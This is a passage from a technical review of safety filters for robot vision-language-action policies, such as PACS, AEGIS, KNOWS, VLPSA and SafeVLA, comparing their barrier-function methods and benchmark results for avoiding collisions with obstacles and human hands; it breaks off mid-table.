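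That is still far from an industrial safety requirement. Performance level d permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The successful sorting runs averaged 33 seconds, and 120 trials of that length would total about 66 minutes.

The case for safety therefore rests on the proof, which PACS takes from Thumm and colleagues along with its assumptions. The trials were poorly suited to exposing a mistake in these assumptions, because they define a violation using the same reachable sets. If a hand moved faster than the assumed limit, both the filter and the count of violations could miss it.

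The assumption that people do not move into a painful contact is especially hard to meet in the feeding task. A head weighs roughly 4.5 kilograms, so if a person leans forward at 5 centimetres per second, their head has about 0.006 joules of kinetic energy, more than five times the limit that PACS applies to the fork.

The trials are better evidence about performance. The 11 extra successes out of 30 in the sorting task are unlikely to be luck. The claim that PACS does not lower the success rate is less certain. PACS succeeded in 96 of 120 trials and the unfiltered policies in 95, but the uncertainty in the difference is about 10 percentage points either way. Römer and colleagues had predicted that the success rate would stay within 5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. The results are consistent with this prediction, but there were too few trials to confirm it.

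### Is steering away always so costly?

Barrier functions reached a success rate of only 0.04 with a learned policy, but later experiments with other filters and policies had more favourable results. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a steering filter to π0.5 in simulation, with objects moving through the arm's workspace. Task success barely changed, from 62.9 to 61.4 percent, while the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object fell from 65.6 to 27.3 percent.

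Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, found that steering can even raise a policy's success rate. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 49 percent of runs without a filter and in 56 percent with their filter. An earlier filter that protects only the gripper raised success further, to 68 percent, but allowed about three times as many collisions. In one group of tasks, however, success with their own filter fell from 50 to 39 percent. They observed that failures arose when the filter had moved the arm off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

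Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well the controllers performed without a filter. In the benchmark, a collision often makes the task fail, for instance by ending the run, so preventing collisions can make up for the harm done by detours. In the PACS simulation, the original controller succeeded 91 percent of the time despite the ball, so avoiding the ball could raise the success rate only slightly.

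The method of steering matters too. Wilkinson and colleagues also treat the action chunk as a continuous path, and their filter limits how far the arm strays by pulling it back towards that path after each detour. The training of the policy may also matter, since π0.5 learned from a wide range of robot data before its final training, while the simulated policies in the PACS tests had only 200 demonstrations of a single task. But broad training is evidently not enough by itself, because π0.5's success fell to 5 percent in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where an obstacle on the direct path forced a detour in every trial.

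These later experiments suggest that the 0.04 result reflects one filter, one kind of policy and one set of tasks. None of them includes PACS, so they do not show which method is better for a given task.

The average success rate can also stay the same while the way runs end changes. On Agarwal's scenes with stationary hazards, success was about 60 percent with or without the filter, but most of the successful runs without it had disturbed the hazard on the way. Far more runs succeeded without a collision when the filter was on, although the share that avoided the hazard and then failed the task also rose, from 1.5 to 21.9 percent. A harmless failure is clearly better than a collision for a worker at the bench, but someone still has to complete the unfinished task.

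Braking has a clear safety advantage because PACS, like SARA shield, always has a verified way to stop. A steering filter has to find a safe command at every step, and sometimes there is none. When that happens, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original action, so the paper presents its reduction in collisions as an experimental result without a guarantee.

### When the path stays blocked

Waiting works only if the obstacle moves out of the way. If somebody puts a toolbox between the arm and the bracket, PACS stops the arm in front of it. The policy supplies a new chunk about five times a second, and one of these could in principle lead around the toolbox. But a policy trained only on direct reaches is unlikely to produce such a path, so the arm will normally wait until someone moves the toolbox.

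Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning. The obstacles in the drawer and sponge tests were stationary, and even a damaging detour was better than no detour. With steering, GR00T N1.5 got through 40 percent of trials without a collision, whereas an arm that braked and waited would presumably have completed almost none. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for letting the filter leave the path.

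A moving obstacle can block the path indefinitely if it is a person waiting for the arm to move. For example, the worker may want to take the bracket from underneath the gripper. The arm has stopped because the worker's hand is close, and the hand stays close because the arm is in the way. One of them has to back off, but PACS cannot make the arm do so unless the policy proposes it. This limitation is worse in the feeding task, where halting with the fork in someone's mouth satisfies the energy limit, but a person who starts to cough needs the fork out.

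Stopping can even be dangerous when the obstacle cannot stop either. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a mobile robot in a corridor as stretchers approach faster than it can move. A robot that stops remains in their path. The method that worked had the robot turn into a side room, wait, and then continue. In a similar hallway in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), however, two of the three methods sent the robot back to a side pocket whenever the obstacle came near, so it stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal.

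An arm could retreat by reversing along the path it had just taken, which would put the task at less risk than swerving. It would pass only through joint angles it had already occupied, so its positions would remain similar to those in the policy's training data. PACS does not reverse the arm. Reversing would also need its own reachability check, since the worker's other hand may be behind the arm by then.

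## AEGIS and its successors: correcting the actions of vision-language-action models

With PACS, the arm waits until its path clears. A filter that corrects each action's direction can take the arm around an obstacle instead, although the detour may lead the policy into states unlike those in its demonstrations. Several such filters for VLAs build on AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *VLSA* (2025). AEGIS places a control barrier function between a pretrained VLA and the arm, so the VLA needs no retraining.

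### How fast the distance may fall

Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line towards an obstacle, and h is the distance between them. The filter lets the distance shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

AEGIS sets α to 10 per second. If the obstacle is stationary and the gripper approaches at speed v, the distance changes at a rate of −v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ 10h

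In this example, the barrier function h is the distance between the gripper and the obstacle. The gripper may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. If it always moves as fast as the rule allows, the distance follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−10t), which halves every 0.07 seconds and never reaches zero. A slower approach leaves a larger distance, so a gripper that starts clear of the obstacle stays clear.

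A larger α lets the gripper keep its speed for longer but demands more of the hardware. In simulation, AEGIS corrects 20 actions a second, so each action lasts 50 milliseconds. In that time, a gripper moving at 10h covers half the remaining distance. With α at 20, it would cover the full distance and touch the obstacle by the next correction.

The rule also assumes that the gripper reaches its commanded speed at once. At 20 centimetres it allows 2 metres per second, but an arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 centimetres to stop from that speed. With an additional cap of 1 metre per second, full braking could stop this arm in time from any speed the rule allows.

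A hand that moves towards the gripper uses up part of the permitted closing speed. At 1.6 metres per second, the speed that ISO/TS 15066 assumes, the limit becomes

v ≤ 10h − 1.6

When the hand is 30 centimetres away, the gripper may advance at up to 1.4 metres per second. At 16 centimetres it must stand still. Any closer, the limit is negative and the gripper must retreat, at 1.1 metres per second or faster when the hand is 5 centimetres away. SARA shield is less strict, because it accepts a stationary arm as safe even if a hand touches it. Retreating has risks, such as hitting a second person behind the arm, and the arm may be too slow. If it can retreat at no more than 0.5 metres per second, no command satisfies the rule once the hand is within 11 centimetres.

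A filter that ignores the hand's speed still applies v ≤ 10h, so at 5 centimetres it lets the gripper advance at 0.5 metres per second when it should be retreating. Updating the hand's position does not fully correct this. *VLA-Stem* (2026) compares its method with a version of AEGIS that receives the obstacle's current position but does not estimate its speed, and calls that version purely reactive.

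### Choosing the nearest safe action

In three dimensions, many actions satisfy the rule. The filter picks the one closest to the VLA's proposal by solving

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖²

subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh

Here x is the robot's state, u the command and u_VLA the command the VLA proposes. The function f describes how the state changes without a command, and g how a command changes it. The gradient ∇h gives the effect of the robot's motion on h, and ∂h/∂t the effect of the obstacle's motion. For the hand in the example, ∂h/∂t is −1.6. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. In AEGIS, the filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needs.

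Suppose the gripper moves at the commanded velocity, a stationary obstacle is 5 centimetres away, and the VLA commands 0.8 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.3 sideways. The filter lowers the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. As the gripper gets closer, the filter keeps reducing its forward speed, and the sideways motion carries it past the obstacle.

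When the VLA steers the gripper straight at the middle of the obstacle, there is no sideways motion to preserve, and the gripper slows to a halt in front of it. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a detour for this case. If the VLA's action chunk leads through an obstacle, the filter compares a route to the left with one to the right and favors safe actions that follow the better one, without changing the constraint itself. In 320 simulated runs per method, the share of collision-free runs rose from 64.7 percent with AEGIS to 69.1 percent, and the share that also completed the task rose from 47.2 to 49.7 percent. These differences of 14 and 8 runs could be due to chance.

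### How AEGIS finds the obstacle

A barrier function needs a distance, but a VLA works from images and does not output distances. AEGIS therefore runs its own perception system at the start of each task. First, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V, a generative model that answers questions about images, receives a camera image and the VLA's instruction and names the most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton". The detector GroundingDINO then draws a box around the object that best matches this name, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits.

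A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. For any direction n, the gap between the two ellipsoids is

h = n · (c_g − c_o) − w_g − w_o

where c_g and c_o are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and w_g and w_o are their half-widths along n. If the centres are 15 centimetres apart along n and the half-widths are 6 and 4 centimetres, h is 5 centimetres. Whenever h is positive, a flat plane fits between the ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. A badly chosen direction makes the gap look smaller than it is and the filter too cautious. AEGIS therefore keeps turning n towards the direction with the largest gap.

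### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues also built SafeLIBERO, the benchmark on which they tested AEGIS. It takes 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, from an existing collection and adds a household object as an obstacle, either near the target or across the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenes has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 runs. According to Agarwal, the benchmark's code counts a collision when the obstacle moves more than 1 millimetre.

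The VLA was π0.5. When it could move the gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7 to 77.9 percent and task success from 50.9 to 68.1 percent. The table gives the results with rotation allowed.

| Group of tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (layout varies) | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
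| Goal (task varies) | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object (target varies) | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long (several steps) | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose on average, partly because the arm less often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, but it fell by 8 percentage points in the long tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute failures after a detour to unfamiliar states, for example when the filter has pushed the gripper unusually high above the table. This can happen more often in a task with several steps. The fall may not be reproducible, however. When Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran AEGIS, success in the long tasks rose from 39.5 to 45.0 percent, which is within the margin of error.

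The improvement in collision avoidance is much better established. When Agarwal re-ran the full-motion version, 69 percent of runs were free of collisions. The figure was 71 percent in *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) and 73 percent in the re-runs by Wilkinson and colleagues, although each study counted collisions somewhat differently. All three also found that the robot completed the task without any collision in 50 to 54 percent of runs with AEGIS, compared with 15 to 19 percent with π0.5 alone.

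Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm in two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. They report that the unfiltered VLA hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but they give no counts. None of their tests involved people.

### Why collisions remain despite a proof

With AEGIS, 31 percent of the full-motion runs ended with a collision, although the theorem behind it rules out the gripper ever hitting the obstacle. In the theorem, h starts positive and the constraint keeps it positive, so the ellipsoids enclosing the gripper and the obstacle stay apart, and therefore so do the gripper and the obstacle.

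One reason is that the theorem assumes correct perception, which in AEGIS begins with a generative model, GLM-4.5V. If GLM-4.5V names the wrong object, the filter protects that object and ignores the real obstacle. Agarwal saw this in 6 of 624 runs with a different vision-language model, which gave the same plausible but wrong name each time. Replacing the VLA would not change these errors, so AEGIS technically meets Wan and colleagues' condition that the gate must not rely on the model it checks. But it relies on another generative model whose error rate nobody has bounded. In Wan and colleagues' bound, this error rate is part of Γ, the state-estimation risk.

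The later steps can also go wrong. Discarding the outermost fifth of the points removes stray measurements, but it may also remove the points on a pan's handle, so that the handle sticks out of the ellipsoid that should enclose the whole pan.

The other reason is that the theorem covers only one obstacle and the gripper, so the forearm may hit the obstacle, and the gripper may hit anything that AEGIS did not identify as the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, but perception explains only part of the problem. When Agarwal gave a gripper-only filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, collisions still occurred in 21.9 percent of runs. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced this to 14.4 percent.

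### Other VLAs and simulated hands

AEGIS changes only the VLA's output, so it can in principle be attached to any VLA that commands gripper motions. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of AEGIS with three VLAs. They used the benchmark from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), partly because earlier benchmarks, including SafeLIBERO, contain no close interaction with people. In one group of tasks, the arm must avoid simulated human hands holding objects. Some hands move, and others have postures absent from the benchmark's training data.

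Each table entry gives the share of 450 runs near these hands in which the robot broke a safety constraint. CarryOn has its own filter, which predicts where the gripper and any carried object will go during the action chunk. The filter allows only the actions before the first one that would bring either too close to something. If the first action in the chunk would do so, the filter makes the gripper retreat.

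| VLA | No filter | Adapted AEGIS | CarryOn's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct | 69% | 41% | 26% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67% | 46% | 22% |
| π0.5 | 74% | 52% | 28% |

AEGIS reduced violations by more than 20 percentage points with each of the three VLAs, so it remains useful when the model changes. But the remaining violation rate ranged from 41 to 52 percent, whereas a bound like the one Wan and colleagues derive would be the same for all three. The rates probably differ because some VLAs encounter the filter's gaps, such as unprotected links and unnamed objects, more often than others. A manufacturer that replaced its VLA would have to measure the violation rate again.

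The figures may be unfair to AEGIS, since Wang and colleagues adapted it themselves to compare with their own filter. CarryOn's filter had the lower violation rate, but near the hands, π0.5 completed the task without a violation in 8 percent of runs with that filter and 12 percent with AEGIS.

### Finding obstacles through the VLA's attention

A large vision-language model is too slow to consult at every control step, so AEGIS identifies its obstacle only once. If a worker's hand enters the scene a second later, AEGIS does not account for it. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow step with a filter called KNOWS, which identifies the object the VLA is reaching for and treats every other object as an obstacle.

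KNOWS identifies the target from the VLA's internal attention. Models like π0.5 divide an image into patches, and many small components called attention heads compute how strongly each patch should influence the next action. In four trial runs, Park and colleagues compared all the heads in π0.5 and found that a few of them concentrated on the object the arm had to pick up or the place where it had to put it. KNOWS reads one of these heads, which takes 0.8 milliseconds. It adds up the attention each object receives over several recent steps and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the highest score counts as the target only if it scores clearly higher than the others. Otherwise KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle.

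At the start of a run, KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each object, and a tracker then updates the ellipsoids' centres 20 times a second. Each step takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the arm stops.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves from one point to another in 1.5 seconds and then stays there. They compared KNOWS with a filter similar to AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks.

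| Obstacle | Result | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Collision | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Stationary | Success without collision | 16% | 59% | 57% |
| Moving | Collision | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Moving | Success without collision | 21% | 26% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the outdated position made the simpler filter almost useless, while KNOWS did as well as before. Park and colleagues describe the two filters as comparable with stationary obstacles, but KNOWS had about a third more collisions. In the long tasks with an obstacle across the path, KNOWS collided in 39.5 percent of runs, compared with 14 percent for the simpler filter.

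The faster method makes the safety argument depend on the VLA again. If the VLA mistakes a worker's glove for the bracket, the attention head would probably concentrate on the glove, and KNOWS would then remove the glove from its list of obstacles. The VLA can thereby add actions to the certified set, which Wan and colleagues' theorem does not allow.

A further experiment suggests this concern is realistic. In 80 runs of the long tasks, Park and colleagues found that the amount of attention on the correct object early in the run predicted success with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. This is far better than the 0.45 that Godwin found for OpenVLA's confidence. A monitor could use this signal to warn that a VLA is failing. But the result also means that KNOWS's information about the target is least reliable in the runs where the VLA is going wrong.

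A new VLA would require a new search for a suitable attention head. Park and colleagues expect the method to transfer to other models with attention heads, though they tested only π0.5 and suspect that weaker models spread their attention more widely. Spread-out attention should make KNOWS more cautious, because no object then receives clearly more attention than the others. A VLA that concentrates on the wrong object is more dangerous.

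The tests included no people. The researchers trained the tracker to recognise movable objects, so it would probably not detect a hand as an obstacle unless they also trained it on hands. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and its constraint contains no term for the obstacle's speed.

### Following a moving hazard

Agarwal keeps AEGIS's method of naming and locating the hazard but extends the protection along the arm. Five ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds a constraint to the same quadratic program. The filter tracks the hazard with optical flow, which measures how small patches of an image shift from one frame to the next. Every fifth control step, it moves the hazard's ellipsoid by the measured shift. This takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and the quadratic program takes another 2.

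With this filter, the robot still disturbed the hazard in 27.3 percent of runs, compared with 35.7 percent for AEGIS. These figures include runs in which another object pushed the hazard. The robot itself touched the hazard in 13.2 percent of runs with this filter and 23.6 percent with AEGIS, compared with 53.9 percent for π0.5 alone.

Tracking the hazard helped, even with infrequent updates. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the robot disturbed it in 30.3 percent of runs if the filter never updated the hazard's position. The rate was between 22.8 and 24.8 percent when the filter updated the position at intervals ranging from every step to every twentieth step, or once a second.

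Such slow updates were good enough because the hazards moved at only 5 centimetres per second. A hand at 1.6 metres per second is 32 times as fast and would travel 40 centimetres between two of the filter's normal updates. The filter also ignores the speed w at which the hazard approaches. Under a rule that includes it, v ≤ 10h − w, the gripper should stop at a distance of w/10, which is half a centimetre for these hazards but 16 centimetres for the hand. The simulated results therefore give little idea of how well the filter would protect a person.

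Agarwal also tested the filter on an SO-101, a small physical arm, while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it. The filter protected the object but not the hand holding it.

Because the filter uses only the VLA's commanded motion, its constraints stay the same when the VLA changes. Agarwal tested something close to this case by speeding up π0.5, trimming its input and halving the number of steps it takes to turn noise into an action. With the filter on, task success fell by about 4 percentage points, while the collision rate rose only from 22.4 to 22.9 percent. The division of labour between the VLA and the filter worked as intended in that test, but safety still depends on the VLA whenever the filter finds no safe command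 and lets the original action through.

### Protecting the whole arm

Zhen and colleagues' filter, WBAG, extends the protection to every moving link and to the object in the gripper. A held bottle can hit things that the gripper would miss, so once WBAG detects a grasp, it treats the held object as part of the robot. With WBAG, nothing moved more than a centimetre unless the task required the robot to touch it in 97.4 percent of simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, compared with 70.9 percent for AEGIS. WBAG's share fell to 77.5 percent when it ignored the held object and to 68.4 percent when it protected the held object and gripper but not the rest of the arm, so the full improvement required both extensions.

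The simulator identified for WBAG the objects that the task allowed the robot to touch, but a real robot would have to work this out itself. If no command satisfies the constraints, WBAG relaxes them at a penalty, and its formal guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover the moment of grasping, when the held object suddenly adds to the robot's size and the robot may already be too close to something.

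VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and the held object without fitting shapes to obstacles. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks each as occupied or free, and computes h by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

where f is negative and h is zero on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and L and f = −2, the solution is h = x(L − x). It is zero at both walls, positive between them, and largest halfway. In three dimensions the solution is likewise positive throughout the free space, and it is smooth, so it can serve as a barrier function around obstacles of any shape.

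VLPSA applies the constraint at several hundred points on the surface of the arm. A part of the arm between two points could still hit something, so the filter enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points. VLPSA also adds points around any object the gripper picks up.

The equation takes longer to solve when the cells are smaller. With 1-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, one update took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow to keep up with a moving hand. VLPSA uses 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells only around the task, which cuts the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

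On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1 percent for π0.5 alone to 91.2 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for AEGIS. Without the points around the held object, VLPSA reached only 76.7 percent. VLPSA completed the task without a collision in 52.1 percent of runs and AEGIS in 54.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error, so VLPSA's additional collision-free runs mostly ended with the task unfinished.

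Wilkinson and colleagues also tested VLPSA with a real person as an obstacle. A Franka arm running π0.5 put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. Laser scanners and depth cameras supplied the map. VLPSA recalculated h 40 times a second and corrected the arm's motion 150 times a second. In the trial they describe, h stayed positive along the whole arm, and the arm completed the task twice. A single trial can show that the system works in real time, but it can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail.

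Unlike the filters that ignore an obstacle's speed, VLPSA accounts for it with the term ∂h/∂t. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that VLPSA is still limited in how fast an obstacle it can handle, because the map lags behind fast obstacles and the arm's retreat speed is limited. A hand at 1.6 metres per second moves 4 centimetres between two updates. VLPSA also cannot protect a hand that its sensors have not detected, whereas the system Vu described treats unknown space as occupied.

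A mistaken VLA cannot change the map, and a manufacturer could replace the VLA without altering the filter. Everything on the map is an obstacle except the banana and the bowl, which the arm has to touch. A learned detector draws boxes around them, and VLPSA marks the space inside as free. The targets come from the task description, so a mistaken VLA cannot choose them either, but the detector has to place the boxes correctly. Even a correct box could be a problem at the bench if the worker and the arm reach for the same bracket. The worker's fingers would be inside the box, and VLPSA would presumably clear them from the map along with the bracket.

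## Training or constraining the generative model to fit the filter

AEGIS and its successors do not adapt the VLA to the filter, so the two layers can conflict when the filter's detours lead into states that the demonstrations never covered. The argument against strict separation is that developers could avoid much of this conflict by preparing the model for the filter. They can do this through the model's demonstrations, its sampling process, or reinforcement learning.

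### Demonstrations that take the long way round

In Huang and colleagues' drawer and sponge experiments, a steering filter cut π0.5's success rate to 5 percent. Their remedy, InteR-VLA (November 2026), keeps the same filter and changes only the demonstrations.

Each VLA learned a task from 200 demonstrations. Every training set included 50 direct reaches, and the other 150 demonstrations varied by set. In the ordinary set, these were also direct reaches, with obstacles on the table but never in the way. In the "diverse" set, there were no obstacles, and the operators guided the arm along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. In the "multi" set, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the operators moved the arm over it or around either side. Each version then ran on a real Franka arm behind a filter built like AEGIS, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every trial.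 The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

| Task | VLA | Ordinary set, no filter | Ordinary set, filter | Diverse set, filter | Multi set, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket | π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket | GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Close drawer | π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Close drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

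The diverse set's benefit is the more surprising of the two, because its demonstrations contain neither an obstacle nor a filter. They help because when a filter pushes the gripper 10 centimetres to the left, the gripper is now on a route that an operator once took, so the VLA has examples of how to finish from there.

Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof. Let β be the share of varied demonstrations, and let δ again measure how far a set of training states is from the states the arm visits under the filter. Then

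δ_mixed ≤ (1 − β)δ_direct + βδ_varied

so adding demonstrations that lie closer to the filtered states always brings the whole set closer. Suppose δ is 0.3 for the direct demonstrations and 0.1 for the varied ones. With three quarters of the demonstrations varied, the mixed set has a δ of at most 0.15. A policy that errs in 2 percent of its training states could then err in up to 17 percent of the states it meets under the filter, compared with 32 percent before.

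Developers cannot check in advance that their varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states, because those states depend on the scene, the filter and the policy itself. The proof also assumes these states are fixed, but a retrained policy proposes different motions, which the filter deflects differently.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. All versions used the same number of demonstrations, so the gain must come from their variety. On the sponge task, π0.5's success rose as the operators demonstrated one, two and then three ways around the obstacle. With 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, the varied sets still gave success rates of 50 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for the ordinary set. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 multi demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct ones of the drawer task, it closed the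 drawer safely in 65 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent. A manufacturer may therefore not need to record every task in several ways.

With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, training on either varied set raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points over the ordinary set in every setting. The success rate was still at least 55 percent when two obstacles blocked the path at once. With 20 trials per setting, π0.5's gains are far too large to be chance. GR00T N1.5's rise from 8 successes to 14 or 15 could be chance in any one setting, but it recurs across settings.

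None of the 240 filtered trials in the table had a collision, whereas 31 percent of the simulated runs with AEGIS did. The scenes in the table were probably easier, with a single stationary obstacle for the detector to locate. The tests included no people, so it is unclear how well these VLAs would resume after a moving hand had pushed the arm aside.

### A barrier condition inside the sampler

Diffusion and flow-matching models build a motion in many small steps, so engineers can correct it before it is finished. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) applies a barrier function to this process.

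Their model plans a path as a series of waypoints, all of them random at first. At each denoising step the network proposes a small shift for every waypoint, and SafeDiffuser then solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖²

subject to ∇b(x_k) · u_k ≥ −αb(x_k) for every waypoint k

Here u_net contains the proposed shifts, u contains the corrected shifts, and b(x_k) is the distance from waypoint k to the forbidden zone, which is negative inside the zone. The rule has the same form as the one AEGIS applies to the gripper, but it limits the change per denoising step instead of per second.

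Suppose α is 0.2 and the forbidden zone around the worker's hand has a flat boundary. A waypoint 5 centimetres outside the zone may move at most 1 centimetre closer in this step. A waypoint 4 centimetres inside must move outwards by at least 0.8 centimetres. If the network's output would shift this second waypoint 1 centimetre sideways and 0.5 centimetres further in, the correction keeps the sideways movement and replaces the inward movement with 0.8 centimetres outwards. The network starts its next step from the corrected path, so it can adjust the other waypoints to match.

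Each step removes at least a fifth of the violation, so at most about half a millimetre of the original 4 centimetres remains after 20 steps. Under a linear rule like this one, the violation never quite reaches zero. In the maze tests, the safety score should have been at least zero. It was −0.98 for the uncorrected model and less than a millionth below zero for SafeDiffuser. Xiao and colleagues attribute SafeDiffuser's small shortfall to computation errors or violations between samples.

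The correction raised the time per denoising step in the maze from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds, or from about 2 to 27 seconds for a path that takes 256 steps. It can also trap waypoints, because a waypoint that is outside the zone can never cross the zone. A waypoint that lands on the wrong side of an obstacle early on may stay there and distort the path. SafeDiffuser has two variants that start with a loose condition and tighten it towards the end.

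*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) addresses the trap by letting the network predict a complete path without constraints, then correcting that path with barrier conditions. The network is trained by flow matching, so it outputs a velocity that carries noise towards a finished motion. The intermediate paths may pass through obstacles because the arm never executes them. The paper proves that the corrected path enters a safe set within a finite time and stays in it. This guarantee requires a stronger rule than the linear one, such as one that makes the violation shrink at a rate proportional to its square root.

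According to *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution*, repeatedly correcting noisy paths by projection also shifts the model away from the distribution it learned. The filter's corrections can then cause the same problem during sampling that they cause when the robot executes a motion. *CS-Pi* (2026) therefore requires a corrected action to be safe and to remain likely under the policy.

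The simplest way to get actions that are both safe and plausible is to draw complete actions from the policy until one satisfies the constraint. If one action chunk in a thousand is safe, this takes a thousand draws on average, or about 78 seconds at the roughly 78 milliseconds π0 needs per pass. *ASAP* (2026) adds that redrawing cannot be relied on for constraints that first appear during operation, because the learned distribution may contain too few safe candidates. CS-Pi combines redrawing with projection inside the flow-matching process to keep the actions plausible without the long wait.

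### What a certified plan covers

The guarantees in this line of work usually apply to a plan. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee for planned trajectories over the planning horizon. SafeDiffuser's guarantee applies at the waypoints, and Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. They also list a "gap between planning and control" among the method's shortcomings.

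The gap between waypoints is a minor problem. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 3.3 centimetres between waypoints 33 milliseconds apart. If both waypoints lie on the edge of a round zone with a radius of 10 centimetres, the straight line between them cuts only 1.4 millimetres into the zone, so a small margin is enough to prevent this.

A plan that avoids the measured position of the worker's hand may still lead to a collision, because the hand can move before the arm gets there. To allow for a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second, the sampler would have to add more than a metre to the clearance for a waypoint two thirds of a second ahead, which would rule out most of the bench. SARA shield needs about half that distance, because it only has to allow for the hand's movement until the arm has stopped.

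Some planners narrow the gap between the plan and what the arm will do by adding an explicit model of the robot. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) guides the denoising with barrier functions and refines the path at each step through model predictive control, which optimises a short stretch of motion using equations for how the arm moves. On a simulated Franka arm, it improved on other planners in safety, task success and planning efficiency, in one scenario with stationary obstacles and three with moving ones. It also ran on a physical arm. *SafeFlowMPC* combines flow matching with online optimisation on a seven-joint KUKA arm, and its three physical experiments include handing an object over to a person. Both methods still rely on assumptions about what the person will do.

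### Safety as a cost in training

Constraints can also shape the model during training. *ConFlow* (2026) adds barrier terms to the training objective of a flow-matching model. In a navigation task with two robots, the model produced fewer collisions than standard flow matching, even when the standard model received guidance during sampling. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) trains a policy together with a safeguard that needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether each motion is feasible.

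Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning. Their policy maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on its expected cost:

E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d

The cost c_t is 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. To meet the limit d, training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation. The penalty rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below, so the policy learns to avoid violations as far as the limit requires.

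The tasks took place in simulated homes, where a mobile robot with an arm had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Zhang and colleagues filled the scenes with hazards such as tight corners, fragile items close together, a knife balanced on an edge and active stovetops. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve task performance. Cost is the average per episode.

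| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
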